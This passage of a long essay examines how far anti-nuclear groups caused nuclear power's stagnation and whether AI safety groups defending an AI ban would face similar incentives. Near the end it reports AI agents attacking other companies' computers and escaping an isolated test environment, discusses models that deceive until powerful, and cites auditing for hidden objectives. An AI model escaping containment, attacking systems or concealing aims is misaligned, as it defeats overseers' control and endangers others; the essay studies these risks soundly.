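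The accident of March 1979 therefore can't have started the decline. Devanney, who has no sympathy for the protesters, uses the same dates in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear* to argue that they didn't start it either. He says that the first protest against nuclear power as such took place at Wyhl in 1975, when reactors had already become too expensive. But by then campaigners had demanded the closure of every reactor in the world (in 1971), and 60 citizens' groups had taken part in the hearings on emergency cooling. The groups were active early enough to have contributed to the collapse, so the question is how much they contributed compared with everything else that went wrong in those years.

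### Demand, credit and management

According to Penney, Americans' use of electricity grew by 7.3% a year from 1960 to 1973, but by 2.2% a year from 1973 to 1982. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 and expected the earlier growth to continue would have planned to sell twice as much power ten years later. At the slower rate, it would have sold only about a quarter more.

Utilities soon had far more power stations than they needed. They normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than their customers use at the busiest hour of the year. That margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). Utilities also postponed and cancelled many coal plants in these years, though coal had no protest movement of comparable size.

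Utilities also ran short of money. Consolidated Edison, New York's utility, failed to pay a quarterly dividend in 1974, which frightened investors. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that utilities postponed at least 19 reactors for financial reasons in three months that autumn. Interest rates climbed to about 20% in 1980 and 1981. High rates add more to the cost of a reactor than to that of a gas plant, because most of a reactor's lifetime cost comes before it sells any electricity.

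The industry made its own mistakes. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the first commercial plants at fixed prices and may have lost as much as $1 billion on them. When utilities took over the risk, they ordered much bigger reactors than anyone had experience running. New reactors averaged 604 megawatts in 1970, and those due for completion in 1983 averaged 1,105. Builders started some plants with as little as 10% of the design finished. The manufacturers offered many different reactors, and separate engineering firms designed the rest of each plant, which could account for three-quarters of its cost, as Resources' *High Costs, Lower Demand Plague US Nuclear Industry* explains.

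Some utilities were much better at building reactors than others under the same federal regulator. *Nuclear Power: Technical and Institutional Options for the Future* (1992) includes a 1984 observation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that enough utilities had built reactors "within acceptable cost limits" to show that the difficulties were "not insurmountable". National rules and national protest can't explain those differences between companies, though local opposition might explain a few.

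Meanwhile, nuclear power became less competitive. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of nuclear power, calculated in 1981 that the real cost of building nuclear plants had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, against 68% for coal plants. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors had to bear cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers. Cheap gas later hurt even reactors that were already running. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists low gas prices and slow growth in demand among the reasons for American closures. Unit 1, which was undamaged when the neighbouring reactor melted down, shut in 2019, although its licence ran to 2034.

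### Calvert Cliffs

The groups' biggest victory in an American court concerned two reactors on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of any major project. The AEC feared delays and interpreted the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' standards for matters such as warm water discharge, and to keep environmental objections out of any hearing announced before March 1971.

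The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and a local coalition sued the AEC. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The agency itself now had to weigh the environmental harms and benefits of each plant, including plants already under construction. Its director of regulation said the ruling affected 83 reactors. He hoped to limit the delay to six months if he could hire 60 more specialists. Others expected licensing to stop for up to a year.

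Walker considers the AEC largely responsible for the disruption and judges that the delays would probably have been less severe if the agency had complied fully from the start. The ruling did little to discourage customers, who ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973 than in any other two years. Regulators issued only two full-power licences in 1971 but 15 in 1973, so the backlog was temporary. Calvert Cliffs opened in the mid-1970s and still produces electricity.

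The lasting effect was that every later applicant had to compare its reactor with other fuels and other sites, and opponents could dispute the comparison.

### What happened in the hearings

Citizens could challenge a plant by becoming intervenors, meaning formal parties to its licensing case. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* says that activists legally challenged 73% of licence applications in the early 1970s, and treats the resulting regulatory burden as the main cause of the industry's decline.

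A high rate of challenges is weak evidence of their effect. Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), examined 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, only a third involved well-funded intervenors. Many of the other intervenors were neighbours without a lawyer, who did little more than observe. One group in North Carolina filed 223 objections to a plant, and the licensing board let it argue roughly a dozen of them.

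Cohen also classified how the boards resolved roughly 140 of the intervenors' objections. The boards turned down or set aside about three-quarters of them and granted a major request on only five. All 18 objections about reactor accidents failed because the boards ruled that emergency cooling and similar matters belonged in general rule-making. Procedural tricks rarely worked. The average wait for a permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to nearly 38 months for those filed in 1970, but Cohen attributes this mainly to the regulators' own uncertainty about safety and environmental standards.

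Licensing boards sometimes rejected arguments from intervenors that later proved right. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that energy conservation might remove the need for a second reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York. The board approved the reactor, but shortly afterwards the owner postponed it by a year because customers were using less electricity than the company had forecast.

Ehrlich tried to measure the delays. Twenty-four reactor projects that received construction permits between 1975 and 1977 had overrun the regulator's licensing target by an average of ten months. He attributes about six months each to public participation and to safety and environmental questions, with some overlap. Delays during construction were much longer, averaging 26 months across 84 reactors. About 80% of this came from private decisions unrelated to the NRC's rulings. Lower forecasts of demand caused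 more than a quarter of the delay, and financing caused close to a fifth. Four reactors at Shearon Harris were delayed by an average of 54 months because the utility revised its forecasts.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much delay opponents directly caused. Public bodies caused nearly 20% of the delay during construction, and the NRC caused 40% of that share. The rest, about three months per reactor, came mostly from courts, state referendums and other bodies outside the NRC. If opponents caused all three of those months, plus six months of delay in licensing, they would account for nine of the 36 months of total delay, or a quarter. The true share was probably lower, because a hearing adds no delay if the utility has no money to build anyway. Ehrlich warns that one delay often hides another in this way.

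Opponents could still stop a particular plant. Officials in Suffolk County, New York, decided in 1983 that a safe evacuation of the area around the Shoreham reactor was impossible, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner finished the plant for more than $5 billion and received a full-power licence in April 1989. It shut the reactor two months later under an agreement with the state, without selling any power from it commercially.

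### How delay adds to the price

A utility borrows money to build a reactor and pays interest on it until the plant opens. If it borrows at 10% and spends $200 million in the middle of each of six years, its construction bills total $1.2 billion, about what a large reactor cost in Ehrlich's study. The first $200 million collects interest for five and a half years, and the last for six months. By opening day the debt is about $1.62 billion, about a quarter of it interest.

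Now suppose a lawsuit or a new safety rule keeps the finished plant closed for two more years. At 10% interest a year, the debt grows by $340 million to $1.96 billion, even without further construction. At 15%, a realistic rate around 1980, the same delay would add $605 million.

An earlier delay is much cheaper. If the utility has spent only $60 million on land and design when opponents hold up the permit for two years, the extra interest is about $13 million by the time work begins. In both cases, inflation and replacement power add to the cost. Cohen cites estimates that each month of delay in licensing added between a third and two-thirds of a percent to the real cost of construction. Six months would therefore add 2% to 4%, which is a real burden but far too small to explain why reactor costs more than doubled.

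A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a second to operate it, and opponents could challenge both, which made delay late in a project a serious risk. In the late 1980s, executives told the GAO, Congress's audit agency, that this system made a new plant a financial gamble. They also mentioned strong public opposition and state regulators who refused to let them recover all their construction costs from customers. By then anti-nuclear groups had become one reason not to order a reactor, even if they had not been the main reason in 1975.

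### Rules that changed during construction

Safety rules that changed during construction were a bigger problem for builders than hearings. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned through the cables controlling safety equipment. The NRC then required better fire protection, which cost about $1 million per reactor by Ehrlich's estimate. By 1978 the agency was adding 1.3 requirements per working day, according to Penney.

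Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, wrote in 1990 that regulation during the 1970s had increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. The extra materials were only part of the expense. If a rule changes after the pipes are in place, engineers have to redraw the plans, crews have to cut the pipes out, and work on the whole site may be delayed. Builders who had started construction with a tenth of the design finished were especially exposed to such changes.

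The groups influenced some of the rules. Walker says attacks by John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin helped push the AEC to lower its targets for radioactive releases. The Union of Concerned Scientists kept up the pressure over emergency cooling. But even without any protests, regulators would have had to respond to the fire at Browns Ferry and the disappointing results of the government's own tests in Idaho. AI Impacts says it can't tell whether activists deliberately used regulation to slow the industry or the NRC just had no incentive to help anyone build reactors.

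Critics of regulation single out ALARA, the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Jason Crawford explains the objection in *Why has nuclear power been a flop?* (2021), a review of a book by Devanney. If any dose is harmful, no plant is ever clean enough, and what counts as "reasonable" depends on what the industry can afford. Whenever reactors become cheaper, the regulator can ask for more protection, so nuclear power can never undercut its competitors.

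This exaggerates the written rule. In 1975 the NRC told companies to add equipment to reduce routine releases if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem of exposure it prevented. A person-rem is a dose of ten millisieverts to one person. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, preventing one death means avoiding 2,000 person-rem, so the limit was $2 million per life, or roughly $12 million in today's money. American agencies now use similar values when they regulate cars and air pollution.

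Managers and inspectors may well have gone beyond that limit in practice, as the NRC's proposal to abandon ALARA suggests. Cohen's study also shows that the rule let opponents argue in hearings that a particular plant should do better than the general dose limit, though they could not dispute the limit itself. They gained little from the rule. Of 24 objections about normal operation, which included radioactive releases, four led to extra monitoring or tests and none led to a redesign. Much of the expensive equipment was in any case there to prevent or contain accidents rather than reduce routine doses. None of the main cost studies separates the cost of ALARA from that of other rules, so claims that it made reactors unaffordable remain unproven.

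### What the cost studies found

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, then all at the Breakthrough Institute, published the broadest comparison in 2016. They collected overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, and reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost nearly three times as much as those finished before it. Costs rose much less in France and Japan, and fell by about half in South Korea. They concluded that reactors do not inevitably become more expensive as a country builds more of them.

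Two groups of researchers published criticisms in the same journal, *Energy Policy*. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows when construction is delayed. They also questioned the choice of early reactors as a starting point. Alexander Gilbert and three colleagues made similar points about interest and overruns. Both groups doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the state-owned utility without an independent audit. Lovering and her colleagues replied that overnight cost is the right measure for comparing construction itself, because interest rates vary between countries and decades.

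Overnight cost helps show whether builders were learning, but investors also have to pay for financing. The most important finding here is that costs diverged between countries using closely related technology. It holds even without South Korea, because the French increase was also far smaller than the American one.

In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT analyzed why American nuclear plants had become more expensive to build. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, whereas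 in most manufacturing later units cost less.

These results don't rule out regulation as a cause, because a new rule can create work for engineers and supervisors. Brian Potter, who writes about the construction industry, argued in *Why are nuclear power construction costs so high?* (2022) that this happened on a large scale. He places much of the blame on rules that multiplied and changed during construction, and points out that most of the extra money went on labour. Crawford blames regulation more completely, but his essay summarizes Devanney's argument and so adds little independent evidence. Devanney thinks regulators ruined the industry and protesters contributed little. Even if Potter and Crawford are right about the rules, the anti-nuclear groups may not have been responsible for them.

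### France, South Korea and Sweden

France also had large protests but kept building reactors, which suggests that protest alone does not stop them. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge building programme in March 1974 without a parliamentary debate. Tens of thousands of people marched against the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville in July 1977, and a police grenade killed one of them, a teacher named Vital Michalon. Construction continued. Opponents did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where the government dropped a planned plant in 1981, but they did not stop the national programme.

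The difference was in the institutions. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered series of nearly identical reactors from a single manufacturer. The state guaranteed its borrowing, and French citizens had few ways to challenge a plant in court. These institutions could overcome protest, but they did not guarantee that construction would go well. France's national auditors found in 2012 that the real construction cost per unit of capacity had roughly doubled between the first and last plants of the programme. France then had more nuclear power than it needed, so it started building no reactors between 1991 and 2007. The next one, Flamanville 3, took 17 years to connect to the grid and cost about four times its original budget, mainly because of design changes and faulty welds.

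South Korea began building reactors under military governments that tolerated little dissent, which might explain its low costs, but it kept building after becoming a democracy in 1987. Its protesters were strong enough to block several proposed sites for nuclear waste. In 2017 a new president who wanted to phase out nuclear power halted work on two reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them. After a month of study, 59.5% voted to do so. The country's worst setback before that came from the industry itself, when investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts. South Korea had a standard design, steady orders and builders who moved from one site to the next, none of which American utilities had managed to arrange.

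Swedish opponents won a national promise to end nuclear power, then waited decades for it to take effect. A year after Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum with three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The option that won the most votes allowed the country to finish and use twelve reactors, and parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last. All twelve were finished by 1985. The government forced two to close, in 1999 and 2005, and in 2010 parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. Owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because low electricity prices and a tax on nuclear capacity had made them unprofitable.

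Sweden's opponents therefore had little effect on the reactors already planned, but more on any that might have followed, because the law ruled out new plants for many years. Demand also mattered, because Sweden, with twelve reactors and abundant hydropower, had little need for more.

### Germany from Wyhl to 2023

In Germany, the opposition spread from a single building site to the national government. Protesters occupied the site at Wyhl in February 1975, and the plant was never built. Huge demonstrations followed at other sites, including Brokdorf, where the owners nevertheless completed a reactor. In 1980 activists from this movement helped found the Green Party, which entered the national parliament three years later. The Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government, turned against it after Chernobyl. The two parties formed a coalition in 1998 and agreed with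 the utilities to limit the life of each reactor. A 2002 law banned new reactors.

Rising costs and slow growth in demand also affected Germany, where builders started no reactor after 1982. Economics could explain much of that halt, but not the closure of profitable reactors. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' working lives by an average of 12 years, worth perhaps €73 billion in extra profit to their owners.

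The Fukushima accident came five months after that law passed parliament. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest plants to shut down. Large crowds protested against nuclear power, and her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg on 27 March 2011 after governing it for 58 years, and a Green became its premier. An ethics commission recommended ending nuclear power within a decade, and in June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so by 2022. The energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine delayed the last closures only until April 2023, with the Greens back in government. By then, studies had attributed about a thousand deaths a year to the earlier closures, but Germany had kept the policy.

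Charlie Harrison, who studied several protest movements during a summer project on existential risk, estimated that protests raised the probability of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. Using the same method, he estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points.

Harrison estimated these numbers by judgment after a few hours of reading about each case, rather than calculating them from data. He disclosed that he had taken part in protests against AI. His first version measured influence as 100% minus the chance that the event would have happened without protest. A reader pointed out that this assumes the event was certain to happen with the protests, and Harrison corrected the definition.

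His range seems reasonable for the 2011 demonstrations alone, because Fukushima had frightened many people who never joined one. It is too low for the whole movement since Wyhl. Without that movement, there might have been no Green Party strong enough to threaten Merkel and no 2002 plan for her to return to. Fukushima had no such effect in France or Britain, which kept their reactors and their plans for new ones. The accident explains the timing of Germany's decision, but much of the difference between Germany and those countries came from what activists had built over the previous 36 years.

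### The reply that opponents made reactors safer

Defenders of the groups say that much of the cost they imposed was worthwhile because it improved safety. Ivan Selin, then chairman of the NRC, said in 1992 that the protests of watchdog groups had pushed his agency in the right direction on safety. The groups often attacked the NRC, so he had little reason to flatter them. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* goes further and traces the industry's safety culture to the protesters at plants such as Diablo Canyon, who had to master the engineering and the law to oppose the plants credibly.

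The record supports a more modest version of the claim. Opponents hired the geologist who found the fault at Bodega Bay, and they forced the AEC to defend its cooling rules in public. At Diablo Canyon, protesters were right to doubt the safety assurances, though the most embarrassing discovery came from inside the company. In September 1981, just after the NRC had licensed the plant for testing and while protesters were blockading its gates, a PG&E engineer noticed that the designers had used the wrong diagram for some of the earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the licence.

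Anyone who credits the groups with safer reactors, as this reply does, must also accept that they helped make reactors more expensive. Likewise, if the groups were powerful enough to shape the rules, they deserve some credit for the low death rate that their critics like to cite. How much credit depends on which rules prevented accidents, and nobody has worked that out. Safer operation may also have helped the industry by preventing another accident like Three Mile Island.

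### Where the opposition mattered most

The fifth premise is only that the groups' opposition helped to cause the stagnation. This is true in the United States, but the groups were not the main cause. Without them, weak demand and scarce money would still have ended the boom of the early 1970s, and poor management would still have made many of the plants expensive. The groups added some delay and influenced some rules. They probably mattered more after 1979, when fear of a long public fight gave utilities another reason not to order more plants.

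Opposition was largely responsible for Germany's decision to close working reactors, but only partly responsible for the earlier end to construction. It also caused the stagnation in countries where voters decided the matter directly. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and the country has never generated nuclear power. Italy closed its plants after a 1987 referendum, though Chernobyl probably influenced the vote more than any campaign did. Anti-nuclear groups limited Sweden's nuclear programme but did not stop it. In France and South Korea they defeated individual projects but had little effect on how much nuclear power was built overall.

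Opponents were therefore most effective where they could turn public fear into votes, either in a referendum or for a party whose support larger parties needed. Licensing hearings, where American groups spent much of their effort, gave opponents far less power.

The dates also limit what the critics can conclude from the American case. Reactor orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, when the evidence on safety was still thin and the groups had respectable reasons for concern. Their failure to change position later can't have caused that collapse. It could only have prolonged the stagnation or helped to close running reactors, as it did in Germany.

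## Whether the comparison with AI safety groups holds

People with very different hopes for AI cite the stagnation of nuclear power and draw opposite lessons from it. Few of them examine the sixth premise, that an AI safety group defending a restriction on general AI would be in the same position as the anti-nuclear groups.

### Who draws the comparison

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He called the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He sees the same principle behind calls to slow AI, and thinks any delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. His history is weak, since legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German air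 pollution policy in the early 1970s, and American reactor orders collapsed mainly because demand and money ran short.

The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied that Andreessen had overlooked solar power. Builders were adding about 400 gigawatts of panels a year, almost the capacity of all the world's reactors. Panels work only part of the time, so these produce about as much electricity as 70 gigawatts of reactors. Still, a society that gave up nuclear power found a substitute in solar, although coal killed a great many people in the meantime.

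Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thinks exaggerated fears could hold back AI as they held back nuclear power. Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, blames oil companies for the fear of reactors, but there is little evidence that they caused it. He also objects to how campaigners choose their messages, and describes a study in which a British group tested which messages alarm people about AI. Warnings of human extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. A campaigner who chose arguments because they alarm people would be doing what David Pesonen did at Bodega Bay, though the danger there turned out to be real.

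Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviewed an online debate about pausing AI, in which nearly all the participants considered AI dangerous. Alexander argued that regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones, such as nuclear power, new medicines and housing in San Francisco. He thought this should depress someone who worries only about spam, but that someone who expects AI to destroy the world might accept it. Dozens of US reactors opened between 1975 and 2023, and one at Three Mile Island melted down. Alexander was therefore wrong to write that the NRC had allowed no plants to be built in those years and that the country had no major accident after 1975.

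Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, feared that a pause might never end. He put the chance of an open-ended legal halt lasting more than ten years at 10% to 50%. One of his examples was Germany's moratorium of March 2011, which was meant to last three months. The example is less clear than he suggests, because Germany had already planned a phase-out in 2002. His better argument was that a halt would continue by default, since nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe, and campaigners had demanded the same proof for reactors in 1971.

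Jeffrey Heninger argues from this history that ordinary regulation could sustain a long halt to AI without great harm. Barnett doubts that a halt could last without intrusive surveillance, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Heninger replies that governments can watch the few companies that make the most advanced chips.

Most of these writers have something at stake. Andreessen is a billionaire, as Hagy (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*. His firm invests in AI companies and helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Ng sits on Amazon's board and runs a fund that starts AI companies. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. On the other side, AI Impacts, which published Heninger's essay, has received grants from AI safety donors.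 Alexander now helps evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give away about $45 million in its first round.

Scholars have paid little attention to this comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. The behaviour of campaign groups is not among their main themes, which are the early control of new technologies, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

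### Where the money comes from

The large anti-nuclear groups relied heavily on small donations from members, whereas AI safety groups get most of their money from a few very rich donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main funders, including these five.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
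| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Several major donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 grants on Manifund's full list, though the list may count some money twice. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its figure for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

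A group with one large donor has little need to frighten the public with mass mailings. It does need to keep that donor's confidence, and a donor who has decided that AI is dangerous may not welcome a grantee's finding that it isn't. But concentrated funding could also allow a quicker change of position than at the Sierra Club, whose members could never all change their minds at once. If Moskovitz and Tuna concluded that the danger had passed, much of the field would lose its funding within a few years, even if its staff disagreed.

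Many of the new donors would lose money from a ban. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was valued at a record $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

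The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that donors' shared stake in Anthropic will shape which safety work gets funded. If that is right, AI safety groups are more likely to ask for a restriction too late, or give it up too early, than to defend it for too long. Critics see the opposite incentive in the anti-nuclear groups, whose donors had not made their fortunes from reactors. The essay also gives a reason to doubt its prediction, since employees of drug companies often give to the drug industry's critics.

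Some funders try to avoid the conflict. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would by default donate its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, and Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their staff. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet he lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his funding priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his money, avoids recommending work that would "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", a policy closer to discouraging threat appeals than to rewarding them.

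The groups that want a ban may be less exposed to these pressures. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the best-known call for a pause, received a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 that it valued at about $665 million. An organization with that much money can keep a position for decades without pleasing donors or members. Most groups have no such reserves. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that many of them remember the Future Fund, whose grantees faced demands to return their grants after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

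### Names and careers

Beyond Nuclear could hardly endorse a reactor under a name that commits it to opposing nuclear power. PauseAI would have the same difficulty calling an AI system safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would find it even harder to change their position, because their book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the Center for AI Safety could call a system safe and still be doing its job, and so could METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

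Many people who work on AI safety also use AI every day and like it. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of leading AI companies organized with two policy nonprofits. The nuclear industry also had dissenters, but three General Electric engineers resigned before they joined the campaign against reactors in 1976.

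People move both ways between AI safety groups and AI companies, so a safety researcher who decides that the danger was exaggerated can often find a better-paid job at a company. This makes it easier for researchers to change their minds, but if they go, the groups could be left with the people who are most afraid. The Sierra Club split in a similar way when its dissenters left to found Friends of the Earth.

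Andreessen thinks safety researchers have a simpler motive. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he wrote that some are "paid to be doomers", and compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while Baptists sincerely campaigned for it. The charge fits campaigners for a ban better than researchers who make AI systems more reliable. If the danger passed, the campaigners would have to find another cause, but companies would still want reliable systems.

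### The industry on the other side

Utilities were short of money and customers when American reactor orders collapsed, so anti-nuclear groups faced an industry already in trouble. AI safety groups face some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to lobby, sue and pay for research. By August 2026 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed a letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download and modify.

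This makes it less likely that a safety group could keep a needless ban in place by itself. If evidence emerged against the ban, AI companies would have the money and skill to publicize it, though they would probably publicize bad evidence against it too. Most proposals would let them keep selling their existing models, so a ban would not hurt them as quickly as the loss of orders hurt reactor makers.

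The AI industry is also divided, which the reactor industry never was. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He had already given $1 million to a political fund that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's employees sided with Anthropic in their political donations.

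Ng suspects that big AI companies talk about danger to hold back competitors who give their models away. If he is right, some AI companies could come to defend a ban, because the owner of the best model allowed under it would profit as long as nobody could legally build a better one. Anti-nuclear groups had no similar business support, apart from whatever they received from oil and gas companies.

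### Stakes without an upper limit

Even the highest estimate of Chernobyl's toll is about a million deaths. Some safety groups fear that AI could kill everyone, so they would need more reassurance before giving up a restriction.

Suppose a ten-year ban delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, so that ten million more people die. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the ban still saves more lives than it loses, on average, as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 20% to 1% after a series of encouraging results could therefore still support the ban, if it would remove more than an eighth of the remaining risk. A person who also counts future generations would support it for a much smaller reduction.

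A group that reasoned this way would seem stubborn to outsiders, much like the anti-nuclear groups, even though it would not be ignoring evidence, because hardly any realistic test could show that the risk was small enough.

The same arithmetic can favour developing AI if stopping it is also dangerous. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of mass death or severe decline within a century. Heninger considers this far too pessimistic. Neither had much data for these probabilities, and a long ban would do the most harm if the risk without AI is high.

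### The record that a ban would prevent

Americans who opposed reactors in 1979 could watch how plants at home and abroad performed over the following decades, and some reconsidered their opposition because of this record.

A worldwide ban on more capable general AI would leave no such record to help people judge whether the ban was needed. Nobody would be running the systems, so critics of the ban would have no years of safe operation to cite, and supporters would have no accidents. If only one country banned the systems, people there could learn from what happened elsewhere, but the ban would do little to prevent a worldwide catastrophe.

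In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies did not stop. If governments had instead imposed a halt at that level and never lifted it, nobody would know that hundreds of millions of people could use stronger models every day without a catastrophe, and nobody would have seen OpenAI's agents attack other companies' computers in July 2026.

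Even a long record of use would be weaker evidence about AI than about reactors. A reactor changes little over twenty years, but each new AI model can do things that earlier ones could not. Many safety researchers also think a capable AI might behave better because it is being inspected, which a reactor can't do. And the record could never include human extinction caused by AI, because no one would be left to write it down.

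Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether the good behaviour of language models was a sign that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, was going well. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, thought it was. Alexander reports that others thought it proved nothing, or was even worrying, because a deceptive system would also behave well until it had the power to do otherwise.

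The point about deception is sound, but it can make a belief immune to evidence. If bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour may only show that it is deceptive, no test of a system's behaviour will justify lifting a ban. In his essay for a16z, Andreessen asked what would falsify the fear of AI. He was wrong to treat the question as unanswerable, but a group that defends a ban should have an answer before the ban begins.

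### Other evidence that could count

Engineers faced a smaller version of this problem with emergency cooling in the early 1970s, and they learned something from experiments on a small model reactor in Idaho before they had an accident to learn from. Researchers could likewise learn from experiments on the AI models that a ban would still allow.

For example, they can check whether their own tests work. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. If auditors kept finding such aims as people hid them better and the models grew stronger, an audit that found no hidden aim in a new system would be real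 evidence of safety. This method has the same weakness the Idaho engineers faced, since an aim that researchers plant in a small system may be easier to find than one that arises unplanned in a more powerful system.

Trends across existing models could also count as evidence. Researchers could give every generation the same opportunities to cheat, deceive or escape. If each generation took fewer of them, supporters of a ban would have to explain why the next one would be different, and if newer models took more, opponents would have to. Groups could make these tests more convincing by publishing in advance what results they expect and which ones would change their minds.

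More direct evidence would require exceptions to the ban. Governments could license a few isolated laboratories to build and study stronger systems, and Barnett was willing to consider a licensing system even though he opposed most kinds of pause. Alexander mentions the objection that a sufficiently powerful AI could be dangerous even inside a sealed test environment. This was speculative in 2023, but OpenAI's agents have since escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. Anyone proposing such laboratories would therefore have to show that their isolation was much better.

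Belrose warned that a pause would also slow the research needed to end it. She argued that alignment research had achieved little before 2020, when researchers had no general systems to study and relied on theory. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that some of the early theory had held up. Belrose's argument is weaker now than in 2023, because a ban today would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4 and years of work still to do on them. It would become stronger again if researchers were still studying the same models 20 years later.

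### How the groups have responded so far

The best test of AI safety groups' openness to evidence would be whether they reconsider a restriction they have won. They have not yet won one that could provide this test, so for now it has to be judged by how they respond to smaller pieces of news.

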